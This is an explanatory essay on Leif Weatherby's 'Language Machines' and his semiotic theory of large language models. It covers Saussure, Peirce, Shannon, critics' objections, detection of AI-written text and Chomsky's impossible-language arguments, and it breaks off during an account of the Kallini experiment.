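# Leif Weatherby's Language Machines and His Critique of How AI Is Discussed

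## Who is Leif Weatherby, and what led him to write about AI?

Leif Weatherby is a scholar of German at New York University (NYU) who studies artificial intelligence as part of culture. His book *Language Machines* (2025) is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Weatherby argues that these models reproduce language as a cultural system of signs without reproducing thought. He disagrees with both critics who dismiss the output as fake language and people who expect or fear a machine more intelligent than any human.

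Weatherby is an associate professor of German and directs NYU's Digital Theory Lab, according to his author page at meson press. NYU Digital Humanities also lists him as its director.

### From German Romanticism to neural networks

Weatherby's first book, *Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ*, is a study of German Romanticism "between Leibniz and Marx", as its subtitle puts it. In an early essay for Romantic Circles, he pairs the storyteller E.T.A. Hoffmann with Johann Beckmann, the eighteenth-century scholar who made technology a university subject.

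In an interview with Robin Manley for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Weatherby pointed out that the founders of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback, had classical educations and drew on Kant. They wanted to know how one system could both manipulate symbols and learn from experience, and Kant had faced much the same problem when he tried to reconcile rationalism with empiricism. In 1943, one of these founders, Warren McCulloch, worked with Walter Pitts to develop the formal neurons from which today's neural networks descend. Weatherby is writing a separate book on cybernetics and German Idealism.

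He also wrote about these interests for a wider public. In "Digital Metaphysics", an essay for The Hedgehog Review, he wanted the speculative energy of early computing directed toward maintenance and politics instead of innovation. He followed it with "Data and the Task of the Humanities" in the same magazine, and he later wrote columns on Netflix and Tesla for The Daily Beast.

The Digital Theory Lab opened in fall 2018 as one of NYU's Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs. The programme's funding had run out by spring 2022, but members still met every two weeks and held a monthly international meeting, according to the Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Spring 2022 Program Summary* (2023). That semester they read nearly everything Alan Turing wrote on computable numbers and artificial intelligence. According to the lab's mission statement, new technologies raise problems too broad for any one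 discipline, so humanists and engineers should work on them together. Most members teach or study literature, media or philosophy. The lab focuses particularly on neural networks and language models, according to NYU Humanities' *Digital Theory H-Lab*. NYU Humanities also lists a summer school on LLMs and culture among the lab's activities.

Weatherby begins his case for the humanities by criticizing them. He told Manley that literary scholars dropped out of serious debate about language and the mind a generation ago or more. Data scientists have since taken up their subject, because the most successful data science systems work on text, and text is where a culture leaves its record. He wants literary theory to join with cognitive science and data science, though he admits that the attempt "might not work at all".

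### How engineers train a model, and how people query it

Training begins with a body of text, which engineers cut into tokens. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that start out random. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The correct next token is already in the text, so the error can be measured. Backpropagation traces this error back through the layers to calculate how much each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) contributed to it. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

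Querying is a separate operation. The software converts the user's words into tokens, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change during querying. Weatherby described training and querying to Manley as compressing a mass of text into "a giant matrix" and then sampling from it, which is a fair simplification (there are many matrices). He emphasizes that the weights are fixed, so whoever queries the model is querying a cross-section of language much as it stood when training stopped. Companies do retrain their models between releases, and they add further training so that the models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In his view, these additions fit poorly with the linguistic core.

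### Signs

Weatherby draws on two theories of signs throughout his work. One comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures were published in 1916. Saussure held that a sign joins a signifier, the sound or written shape, to a signified, the concept. The letters of "tree" are a signifier, and the idea of a tree is the signified. The letters don't resemble a tree, and *arbre* works just as well in French. Saussure therefore called the link between signifier and signified arbitrary, and he looked for a word's meaning in its relations to the other words in the language.

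The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by the way they relate to their objects:

- An icon resembles its object, as a portrait resembles the sitter.
- An index has a real connection with its object, as smoke has with fire or a weathervane with the wind.
- A symbol stands for its object by convention, as the word "cat" stands for cats.

Most signs mix these functions. A passport photograph looks like its owner, and it exists only because light bounced off that person's face. Peirce thought icons had a special use, because people can learn things from them that nobody put in. For example, a person can draw a map from two photographs of a landscape.

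### "Indexical AI"

Weatherby wrote "Indexical AI" with Brian Justie, then a doctoral student in information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles. It came out in the journal *Critical Inquiry* in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and a version of it is the second chapter of Justie's dissertation, *The Nonmachinables* (2023). Weatherby and Justie shared the research and writing equally.

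They start by contrasting it with symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field from the 1950s until about 2000. The classic statement of symbolic AI is the 1975 Turing Award lecture by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. To build a program of this kind that recognises cats, a programmer would have to write down what counts as an ear, a whisker and a tail, and which combinations make a cat. The program's symbols mean whatever the programmer decides, and have no connection of their own to any animal.

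A neural network arrives at the label "cat" differently. The most detailed example given is LeNet, which Yann LeCun's team built in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits, but the same design can recognise a cat. Suppose the picture is grey and 28 pixels on each side, which the computer stores as 784 numbers. A window of five by five pixels slides across the picture, and at each position the network multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights and adds up the results. One set of weights gives a high total at a vertical edge, another at a curve. Four sets of weights produce four maps of the picture, each 24 by 24. The next layer averages neighbouring values and halves the height and width of each map, so moving an ear one pixel to the left makes little difference. Another round of windows and averaging leaves twelve maps of four by four, or 192 numbers. The final layer turns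 these into one score for each possible label, and the network picks the label with the highest score. LeNet had ten labels, one for each digit; an animal classifier would have one for "cat", one for "dog" and so on.

The network outputs "cat" because these particular pixels, passing through these particular weights, produce that label, much as the wind turns a weathervane. At no stage does the network compare the photograph with a picture of a cat, and the label doesn't explain what a cat is. This is what Justie and Weatherby mean when they describe the output as pointing. They would restate "this is a cat" as the hypothesis that if some class includes the training pictures people labelled "cat", it also includes this picture.

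An experiment from 1986 supports their argument. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a small network to detect whether a row of inputs was symmetrical. The network learned weights that cancel each other out whenever the two halves match. It had no step that takes in the shape as a whole, whereas a person would look at the halves and see that they match. This hardly matters for symmetry, since anyone can check the answer, but a bank may act on a creditworthiness score even though there is no rule of logic to check it against.

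Justie and Weatherby call the readiness to trust such output the "naive iconic interpretation" of AI. People see a verdict or a paragraph like one a human would produce and infer that something like human intelligence produced it. Justie and Weatherby trace this habit to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a person. They think the word "learning" encourages the habit because it suggests a likeness to human learning without making clear what the likeness is.

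The article then extends the argument to language, where it is more original but less secure. Modern language models rely on attention, which calculates how much each word in a passage should count when the network processes a given position. In "Mary, even though she doesn't want to, runs", a heavy weight on "Mary" helps to determine the verb's ending. The authors see this as another case of pointing, but one whose results can have qualities that belong to a text as a whole. Their example is a news story about unicorns that OpenAI's GPT-2 generated in 2019. Readers enjoyed it even though it gave the unicorns four horns, because it was so recognisably a piece of science journalism. The authors connect this with what the linguist Roman Jakobson called the poetic function, the side of language that draws on relations among the words themselves. They also declare that the old view of computers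 as syntax machines with no capacity for meaning is finished, and *Language Machines* grew from that claim.

The term "index" raises difficulties here. A photograph of a cat has a physical connection with the cat, and a classifier's label inherits some of it. A language model's weights connect words with other words. Justie and Weatherby cover this case with Peirce's remark about "an index of a peculiar kind", by which symbols in actual use affect one another, but the connection with things in the world is then much weaker. They also misdescribe the softmax function, writing that it sorts attention scores into one group near 0 and another near 1. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these can spread over many words at once, which looks less like pointing to one thing. They cite a rival account by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who holds that image networks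 do form abstract categories from their examples. Their reply draws on the published designs of such networks without examining the inside of a trained one, so it does not settle the matter.

The article ends with an economic argument. A ride-hailing company's algorithm directs a driver to a passenger and both of them to an airport terminal, while other networks choose the route and adjust prices in online shops. Every response gives the system data, even when a driver ignores a suggested turn. Justie and Weatherby argue that neural networks have thus become a "semiotic infrastructure" of capitalism, a layer of signs that directs goods and workers much as roads and cables do. They offer their larger conclusion, that such algorithms are absorbing labour into capital, as a thesis for future work, and give no figures on wages or prices to support it.

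Justie's dissertation does examine some of the labour first-hand. The US Postal Service supplied the 9,298 images of digits that LeCun's team used for LeNet. Three decades later, Justie visited the Postal Service's centre in Salt Lake City, where about 1,100 people decipher the addresses on more than a billion pieces of mail a year that its sorting machines cannot read.

In *Language Machines*, Weatherby turned to Saussure and the structuralists who followed him. He told Manley that nobody has ever been able to survey a whole language, but that an LLM gives researchers a far larger share of one than they had before, in a form they can measure, and "that's what made me write the book".

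### The Cultural AI conference

Weatherby and Tyler Shoemaker organised "Cultural AI: An Emerging Field", where the lab tried out its programme on a mixed audience. The event ran from 9 to 11 March 2026 at NYU's Remarque Institute, according to the notice for one of its lectures, ZfL's *The Anatomy of Indifference* (2026).

The talk that drew the most comment was by Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argued that generative AI retrieves and recombines what people have already written by following formulas. Shalizi added that human culture is formulaic too, and that there is nothing wrong with that. In this view, traditions consist of formulas, so generative AI amounts to mechanised tradition. Weatherby suggested that Shalizi was trying to revive structuralism. Shalizi reported the remark on the blog Three-Toed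 Sloth and was still "meditating" on it a week later.

Maxim Raginsky, an engineer who works on control theory, gave the closing talk and criticized structuralism itself. In the written version, *Artificial Intelligence, Interactive Measurements, and Assemblage Theory*, he objects that structuralists treat a culture or an AI system as a closed whole that regulates itself. Feedback can make a system look closed from outside, but somebody has to build it and keep it running, and eventually it breaks down. Raginsky prefers the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's idea of an assemblage, a whole whose parts can leave and work differently elsewhere. For example, the same model weights can be used in two quite different products. The objection applies to Weatherby because anyone who derives meaning from the whole system has to say where the system ends and who chose what went into it.

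Several speakers took up that question of choice through a comparison with bureaucracy, which Weatherby had already drawn. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked with Weatherby on interpretability, summarised their talks in *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* (2026). The political scientist Henry Farrell described bureaucracies, markets and language models as "coarse-grainings", which discard detail so that people can act without knowing everything. Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they draw on Herbert Simon, whom "Indexical AI" presents as a founder of symbolic AI. Lily Chumley, a linguistic anthropologist, argued that the friendly chat window hides the contracts between an employer and its software suppliers. Abbie Jacobs argued that engineers must turn words such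 as "safe", "fair" and "toxic" into measurements before a machine can use them, and that whoever designs those measurements is already governing.

Recht's main takeaway was Shalizi's phrase "mechanized tradition". In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Recht (2026) wrote that it describes the technology far better than "artificial intelligence" does. Recht, whose own talk was about benchmarks, also doubts that any leaderboard can settle what generative AI is worth. He thinks coders' experience and buyers' spending will decide that.

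Recht also criticized an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, which Haverals presented at the conference. They took Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had a language model write rival versions. Then they asked 186 people to choose between Queneau's versions and the model's. People picked the AI version 55% of the time without labels, 48% with true labels, and 62% when the labels were swapped so that the AI text carried Queneau's name. Language models acting as judges picked it 50% of the time without labels, 30% with true labels, and 64% with swapped ones. Recht found none of this surprising and thought survey experiments were a poor way to study culture. The results do show a bias towards Queneau's name, though, and it was stronger in the models than in the people.

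## How does Language Machines say a language model produces meaning?

In *Language Machines* (2025), Weatherby argues that meaning comes from the relations among words, and that training on enough text turns those relations into numbers. The first three of the book's six chapters cover how literary scholars lost language as a subject, why chatbots fool people, and how people came to use computers through language. Chapters 4 and 5 set out the theory of meaning, and chapter 6 and the conclusion apply it to ideology, writing and education.

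### The ladder of reference

Weatherby uses the phrase "ladder of reference" for the common view that words first of all stand for things, with the physical world at the ladder's foot. On this view, a child learns "dog" when someone points at a dog, and metaphor, poetry and propaganda come later and depend on that link. REINCANTAMENTO's *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need* recounts that Weatherby largely blames the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for the view's hold on American universities. Carnap came to Chicago in the 1930s and brought with him the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between *Sinn* (sense) and *Bedeutung* (reference).

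Weatherby thinks LLMs refute this picture. A model trained only on text has no contact with dogs, yet it produces fluent sentences about them. He concludes that language is first a web of signs, and that reference is one thing people can do with it once it exists. Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, stresses that Weatherby doesn't deny that reality exists. In *Language Machines*, Weatherby also accepts that there are other kinds of meaning, but he calls language a "choke point" that they usually have to pass through.

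The evidence shows only that a program can produce sentences about dogs without access to any dogs. But the people who wrote the training text had met dogs, and the patterns in their sentences come partly from what dogs do. REINCANTAMENTO raises this objection and cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who have asked whether a model's words refer to things through the people who used them first. *What Large Language Models Know*, an essay on the University of Virginia's data science site, also describes the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, as resting on a non-referential approach to meaning. It reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Weatherby, arguing that models make well-formed but false statements because of this design and that scholars should therefore look at reference again.

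In *Computation and its Connotations*, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale objects that Weatherby takes *Bedeutung* to be Frege's term for meaning, as it is in everyday German. Wolfendale argues that Frege's *Sinn* is much closer to meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand one phrase without the other, and people had to discover that they were the same object. The problem is plainer with whole sentences, because Frege gave them only two possible referents, the true and the false. If a sentence's referent were its meaning, all true sentences would mean the same thing. Wolfendale concedes that Frege invited some confusion by explaining a sentence's sense through the conditions that make it true. The misreading matters because it obscures an alternative, which is to reject the ladder but still start from whole sentences and what follows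 from them, instead of from single signs.

### Value

Saussure used the term "value" for what a sign gets from its language. He compared a word to a coin, which a person can exchange for bread or compare with other coins. The coin buys bread only because it has a place in the currency. His best-known example is the French word *mouton*, which covers both the animal and the meat. English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but it has a different value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat.

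Engineers usually explain word vectors by the distributional hypothesis, which holds that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words that usually appear near it. Weatherby uses the term "differential hypothesis" for Saussure's view that a word's value depends on the whole language system, including all the words a speaker could have chosen instead, and not just on nearby words.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how relations can matter when the numbers themselves do not:

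| Word | Vector | After adding 10 to every number |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | (15, 11) |
| man | (1, 1) | (11, 11) |
| woman | (1, 4) | (11, 14) |
| queen | (5, 4) | (15, 14) |

King minus man is (4, 0), and adding woman gives (5, 4), which is queen. Every number in the last column has changed, but the relations are the same, so the same sum gives (15, 14), which is again queen.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the sum only lands near "queen". The usual test also excludes the three words in the sum as answers, because the nearest vector is often "king" itself. Still, when Wolfendale first came across Word2Vec, the program that made this sum famous, he thought it was the clearest vindication of Saussure anyone had produced. If engineers train it twice on the same text from different random starting numbers, the individual values differ, but the relations between words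 tend to be similar.

This result fits Saussure's theory, but it fits the distributional hypothesis just as well, because Word2Vec learns relations between words by predicting their neighbours. *the third Yes*, an essay on the book, points to another difference between Saussure's system and a language model. Saussure's system is a social fact that speakers adjust as they talk, and nobody can decree that "tree" now means "cat". A model's weights, by contrast, come from gradient descent and later corrections by engineers. People can also take responsibility for what they say, which a model cannot do.

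The same essay defends Jacques Derrida, whom Weatherby blames for drawing literary scholars away from the close study of sign systems. In his essays on James Joyce, Derrida discusses two words from *Finnegans Wake*, "he war". In English they suggest that someone wages war, but in German *war* means "was", and *wahr*, which differs by one letter, means "true". The phrase leaves open how many words there are and in which language, and software has to settle a similar question when it cuts text into tokens. In a comment under the essay, someone who seems from the wording to be Weatherby agrees "mostly" about Derrida but still holds him partly responsible for what the next generation abandoned. The commenter also credits this reading of Saussure to the scholar Sarah Pourciau.

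### Redundancy

Value describes a static system. Weatherby explains how a text gets from one word to the next using the work of Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured how uncertain a receiver is about what comes next. A random string leaves the receiver as uncertain as possible, but ordinary language is partly predictable, and Shannon called the predictable share redundancy.

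Wolfendale illustrates the idea with the phrase "Beware of the…". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the next word is "dog" with probability 0.7, "step" with probability 0.2, and anything else with probability 0.1. Shannon's formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

If the three options were equally likely, the uncertainty would be at its maximum of 1.58 bits. The redundancy is therefore 1 − 1.16/1.58, or about 27%.

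Weatherby looks for meaning in this predictable share. The likely continuations share a grammatical role, as nouns, and a meaning, as things that might hurt someone. One set of probabilities reflects both, so he sees no firm line between syntax and semantics. Some endings to an unfinished sentence are more likely than others, and an LLM generates text by following those probabilities.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory because redundancy can be calculated without it. If two nonsense words replaced "dog" and "step" at the same probabilities, the redundancy would still be 27%. Redundancy measures how much pattern there is, but the meaning of the pattern depends on the words and on why people hang signs about dogs on their gates.

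### The poetic function

"Indexical AI" had already borrowed Jakobson's poetic function, one of six functions he distinguished in language. Jakobson found it outside poetry too, as in Eisenhower's campaign slogan "I like Ike", which persuades by its sound. He contrasted it with talk about language, such as "A mare is the female of the horse", which uses a sequence of words to state an equivalence. Poetry uses an equivalence, such as a rhyme, to build a sequence.

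*Language Machines* locates the poetic function in attention. Attention compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of the other tokens in the passage to get a set of weights, then uses those weights to sum the tokens' value vectors. Weatherby argues that the model learns "how the message relates to itself", and that reference and the other functions of language arise from this. He calls the result a "poetic heat map", on which likely next words are hot, and suggests that LLM should stand for "large literary machine". In his view, a model can produce poetry, by which he means the generative potential of language, but only people can write poems, because a poem also needs an intention.

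The heat map conflates attention, which compares the tokens in the passage, with the ranking of the whole vocabulary, which happens at the end, when the network scores every possible next token. The "value" vectors are related to Saussure's value only by name. Attention also picks up any relation that improves prediction, so rhyme is no more basic to the mechanism than geography. In "The capital of France is", for example, heavy weights on "capital" and "France" help the model supply a fact. The history of the technology supports Weatherby better, since models could imitate a style well before they could reason reliably, but that order doesn't prove that reasoning depends on style.

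Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, finds these pages the most challenging in the book and notes two omissions. The first is aphasia and other speech disorders. This is surprising because Jakobson used aphasia to distinguish the ability to select words from the ability to combine them, after observing that patients could lose one and keep much of the other. The second is languages outside the Indo-European family. Weatherby seems to assume Indo-European languages when he writes about language in general, and all his examples are English or German. If the whole system determines each value, then a language like Turkish, which can express an English clause in one word, would be an obvious test.

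### What language and computation are supposed to share

Weatherby says that words and numbers work together so well because they "share form", since both are processes of discovery. For computation he relies on Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. To prove them, mathematicians have to bring in something from outside the system. Language, by contrast, is "greedy" and takes in whatever people invent. For example, the mathematician Warren Weaver made up "Constantinople fishing nasty pink" as an unlikely string of words, and people now quote it. In Weatherby's account, the transformer joins these two kinds of openness.

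Wolfendale thinks Gödel's theorems cannot support Weatherby's argument. The theorems concern deduction, and show that more follows from a set of axioms than its rules can prove. Weatherby reads them as showing a surplus of meaning over syntax. He also uses "computation" sometimes for mathematics and sometimes for software or neural networks. Many useful programs prove nothing, including some that run forever, respond to users, or rewrite themselves. Calculating a rocket's path requires no mathematical discovery either. Training a network does discover a model of the data, but Gödel's results don't directly apply to that.

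Wolfendale adds that language enters computing in more than one way. The programmers of a payment system write down categories such as "product", "beverage" and "latte", while a neural network has to learn an unwritten norm from examples. The weakest step in Weatherby's argument is the comparison between Gödel's theorem and the greed of language. The theorem is about formal systems and the greed of language is an observation about speakers, so a likeness between them gives no reason to expect that a transformer will work.

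### Inference and association

Wolfendale's larger complaint is that Weatherby neglects inference. Wolfendale follows the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who explain a word's meaning by what it contributes to reasoning. Anyone who understands "Tuesday" can infer from "today is Tuesday" that tomorrow is Wednesday. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at every red object may be reliable, but it isn't making a claim, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that they are not green. A blind biologist cannot recognise a tiger by sight but knows that tigers are animals, which matters more for understanding the word "tiger".

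Weatherby treats an image classifier's label as a hypothesis, an idea from "Indexical AI". Wolfendale replies that the classifier infers nothing and that its label is more like the parrot's squawk, which people can act on if it has proved reliable.

Wolfendale partly agrees with Weatherby, accepting that meaning involves more than inference. "That's strange" and "that's queer", used literally, support much the same conclusions but have different associations. An LLM learns implications and associations together from the same text, with nothing to tell them apart. Wolfendale thinks this is why LLMs have generally been better at style than at logic. He accepts that they learn language as a system of signs, but he sees this as a stage on the way to cognition, while Weatherby sees it as separate from cognition. He speculates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they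 answer, may learn to separate implication from association, especially when training rewards answers that a program can check.

### Images, tools and checked answers

Weatherby's theory best fits a model that has learned only to continue text. Many current systems also learn from images. They cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a vector, so part of their input contains no words and is physically linked to the thing photographed. Weatherby told Manley that such systems need a theory of how text and image relate, and that his lab has found only a "very limited" vocabulary for one.

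Tools give a model another connection to the world. Suppose a model can read a thermometer and switch on the heating. It receives the reading as text, "12°C", but the temperature of the room determines that text. Sellars called the step from an observation to a statement a language-entry move, and the step from a statement to an action a language-exit move.

Training can also use checked answers. A program runs the model's code or tests its arithmetic, and the weights shift towards answers that pass. The model can then produce a rare correct answer instead of a common wrong one, so its output no longer depends only on the written record. The claim that LLMs never leave language therefore holds for training on text alone and for plain conversation, but not for these newer systems. The "choke point" claim holds up better, because the thermometer reading still reaches the model as text.

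### Ideology as the most predictable language

Weatherby opened his Jacobin article *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* with a message that a diversity office at Vanderbilt University sent in February 2023 about a shooting at Michigan State University. The message urged people to "come together as a community", and a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. After an outcry, the office apologised the next day. The message interested Weatherby because it was boilerplate of the kind that universities had long written without AI.

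By ideology he means the stock phrases and habits of expression that frame what people say without drawing attention to themselves. He imagines a scale running from poets, who search for unusual combinations of words, to people who use whichever words come most easily. Weatherby looks for ideology on the surface of language, in the things people say most often, whereas Marxists have often looked for its source in the economy and Freudians in the unconscious. He calls groups of words that tend to occur together semantic packages. For instance, "vaxx" tends to appear with "sheeple", "masking" and "research". An LLM's default output consists largely of such packages, so researchers can use it to map them.

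REINCANTAMENTO distinguishes this account from the old charge that language models are parrots. It argues that a parrot repeats content, whereas Weatherby is describing repeated forms, the ways people tend to express things. The essay adds that these habits belong to particular communities, such as people who write in English on certain websites, and not to language in general.

Weatherby tried the idea out by asking a model to summarize two books. It did well with *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, the classic by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. The other book, on Adorno's circle and mathematics, was by Matthew Handelman, a colleague with whom Weatherby has written an essay. The model kept attributing to Handelman the view that mathematics is "socially constructed", which he does not hold.

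Weatherby explains the model's mistake partly by the amount of text on each subject. People have written a great deal about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, but far fewer have written about critical theory and mathematics together. He suggests that these writers include scholars who do call mathematics a social construct and far-right writers who accuse Adorno's circle of spreading "cultural Marxism" and relativism. With little else to draw on, the model repeated the ideas they group together. Weatherby treats the mistake as evidence of which ideas go together in the culture that produced the text.

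A single case like this can show that an error has a pattern worth explaining, but not where the pattern came from, and Weatherby offers his account of the phrase as a guess. The phrase might have come only from the scholars and not from the far right. To find out, someone would have to search the training text, ask several models about other little-known books, and check whether the phrase persists in a model trained without the far-right pages. They would also have to allow for later training, which changes a model's default style.

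### Telling AI text from human text

Weatherby told Manley that "we have no tools to consistently identify" which texts come from a machine. Teachers who think they can tell are "basically wrong", he said, and NYU switched off the detection software Turnitin soon after ChatGPT appeared. He counts the failure to tell machine text from human text as evidence that LLMs have captured language "along its most essential axis".

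Recent evidence counts against Weatherby. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues had people judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five annotators who often used LLMs for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI texts had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. The commercial detector Pangram also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. (One of the study's authors works for Pangram.) Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

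Weatherby's claim was more reasonable when he was writing the book. In the same study GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time. The leading models still do worse on mixed authorship, recognising the AI prose in roughly 77 to 81% of cases where an AI had rewritten or polished a person's text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) warns that evasion techniques can in theory make AI text nearly undetectable.

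Readers' ability to recognise AI text doesn't show that it isn't language. They can recognise Hemingway's style too, and he wrote in English. This ability does remove one of Weatherby's arguments, but it lends some support to another, that models favour the most common patterns in language. If models do this, their prose should be recognisably similar.

### The return of rhetoric

For centuries, European students learned rhetoric by collecting stock arguments and phrases and practising how to combine them. Weatherby thinks students will need similar training now that software supplies language as a service. Wolfendale gives an example of what may be coming, in which one person has an LLM expand a few notes into a long report and the recipient has another LLM condense it into notes again. Weatherby wants literary theory to be central to the new training. Farrell, a political scientist, takes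 him to mean a critical education combined with a thorough understanding of how software turns text into numbers.

Carrigan, another reader from outside literary studies, calls the book "dense, complex and at times frustrating" in *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists*, but also the most original account of LLMs he has come across. It led him to think of LLMs as infrastructure that lets language generate new combinations without depending directly on any one person's mind.

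Barnes (2026), a retired officer who taught analysts their craft, gives the most practical reading of *Language Machines* in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. The views are his own, not the agency's. Analysts learn to ask who wrote a document and why, but he points out that a model's output has no author with a motive to uncover. He wants analysts to check such text for built-in assumptions, document the checks, and study rhetoric as seriously as sources. He would let them use LLMs to generate hypotheses or challenge a consensus, but never for final estimates. He also recommends studying the models' false statements for clues to how ideas connect in public debate. Analysts would first have to find out whose writing the model had learned from, as with Handelman's book.

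## What is remainder humanism, and which critics of AI does he charge with it?

Remainder humanism is Weatherby's name for defining the human by whatever machines cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. He summed it up for Manley as "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly." He likens it to the contest between John Henry and the steam drill in the American folk song. Ted Underwood, another literary scholar, says it defines the human essence as "the shrinking negative space left by technology".

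In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence would beat the best chess players. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought after all. Weatherby thinks ChatGPT changed how people thought about language in the same way. People who had treated fluent speech as uniquely human now said this of the speaker's intention or understanding instead.

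Moving the line isn't always a mistake, since Hofstadter may have learned something about chess. Weatherby objects that critics pay attention only to the line. A critic who has established that ChatGPT doesn't understand has little reason to ask why its sentences come out as they do. In a passage Farrell quotes from the book, Weatherby replies that "computers don't 'understand' computation either. But they do it". He also rejects the critics' phrase "synthetic text" because he thinks all text is artificial.

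Wolfendale, in *Computation and its Connotations*, finds the retreat especially odd in the humanities. Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault taught a generation of scholars to distrust the idea of a self-sufficient human subject, and now many of their readers defend emotion, imagination or life against machines. Weatherby extends the charge to people who expect or fear superintelligence, but he developed it mainly against critics who dismiss LLMs.

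### Chomsky and the language faculty

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that language is a capacity of the mind and that speech and writing are only its outward products. Children learn a grammar from fairly little data, which he explains by an innate faculty that limits the grammars they consider. In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and argued that such an engine can describe and predict usage but cannot explain it.

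Their example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. A program that worked by analogy with "John ate", which doesn't mention the food, might conclude that John refuses to talk to other people. Today's chatbots explain the sentence correctly. The essay also made a moral argument, and Fortune (2023) reported that Chomsky saw ChatGPT's indifference to truth as an example of the "banality of evil".

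Weatherby replied in *The Silicon-Tongued Devil* (Jacobin, 2024), where he compares Chomsky with an old enemy, Henry Kissinger, who had ranked ChatGPT with the printing press in the *Wall Street Journal*. Weatherby thinks Chomsky half agrees with Kissinger, because a technology that threatens to corrupt science and ethics, as Chomsky warns, must be important. Yet Chomsky, he writes, "basically just denies that anything meaningful is even occurring".

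This is a fair criticism of the essay's tone, but something can be dangerous and still reveal nothing about the language faculty. The label "remainder humanism" also fits Chomsky poorly. Weatherby himself told Manley that Chomsky has identified language with cognition since 1957, so Chomsky can hardly have retreated to that position when ChatGPT appeared. Weatherby also said that the 2023 essay reuses examples from *Syntactic Structures* (1957), but the example about stubborn John first appeared in Chomsky's work in the 1980s.

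Weatherby makes a better argument when he says that Chomsky's followers end up "saying that words aren't language". LLMs write grammatical paragraphs without an innate grammar, though they need far more text than a child hears. Anyone who considers these paragraphs irrelevant to linguistics still has to explain where their grammar came from.

### Impossible languages

In their *Times* essay, Chomsky and his co-authors also made the testable claim that LLMs learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn possible ones. If so, the models lack the limits that make human language what it is, and linguists can learn nothing about those limits from the models' success.

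An impossible language, in this sense, has a rule that no human grammar uses, such as one that counts words. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian alongside invented ones, including one that put the negative after the third word of every sentence. The volunteers could learn both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, increased only as they mastered the real rules. In 2020 Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of neural network learned number agreement about as well in unnatural versions of English as in ordinary English, which supported Chomsky.

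Julie Kallini and colleagues ran the best-known test on a transformer in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They turned about 100 million words of English into a dozen artificial languages and trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each. Some languages shuffled the words of every sentence, and others reversed them. The subtlest kind replaced a verb's ending with a marker four words later, so that "She walks home with the dog" became "She walk home with the dog S".

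The researchers measured perplexity, or how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Throughout training, perplexity was lowest for English and highest for random shuffling. With the four-word rule, the gap was small. The model learned to count, but it predicted the marker less confidently than when the marker came right after the verb.

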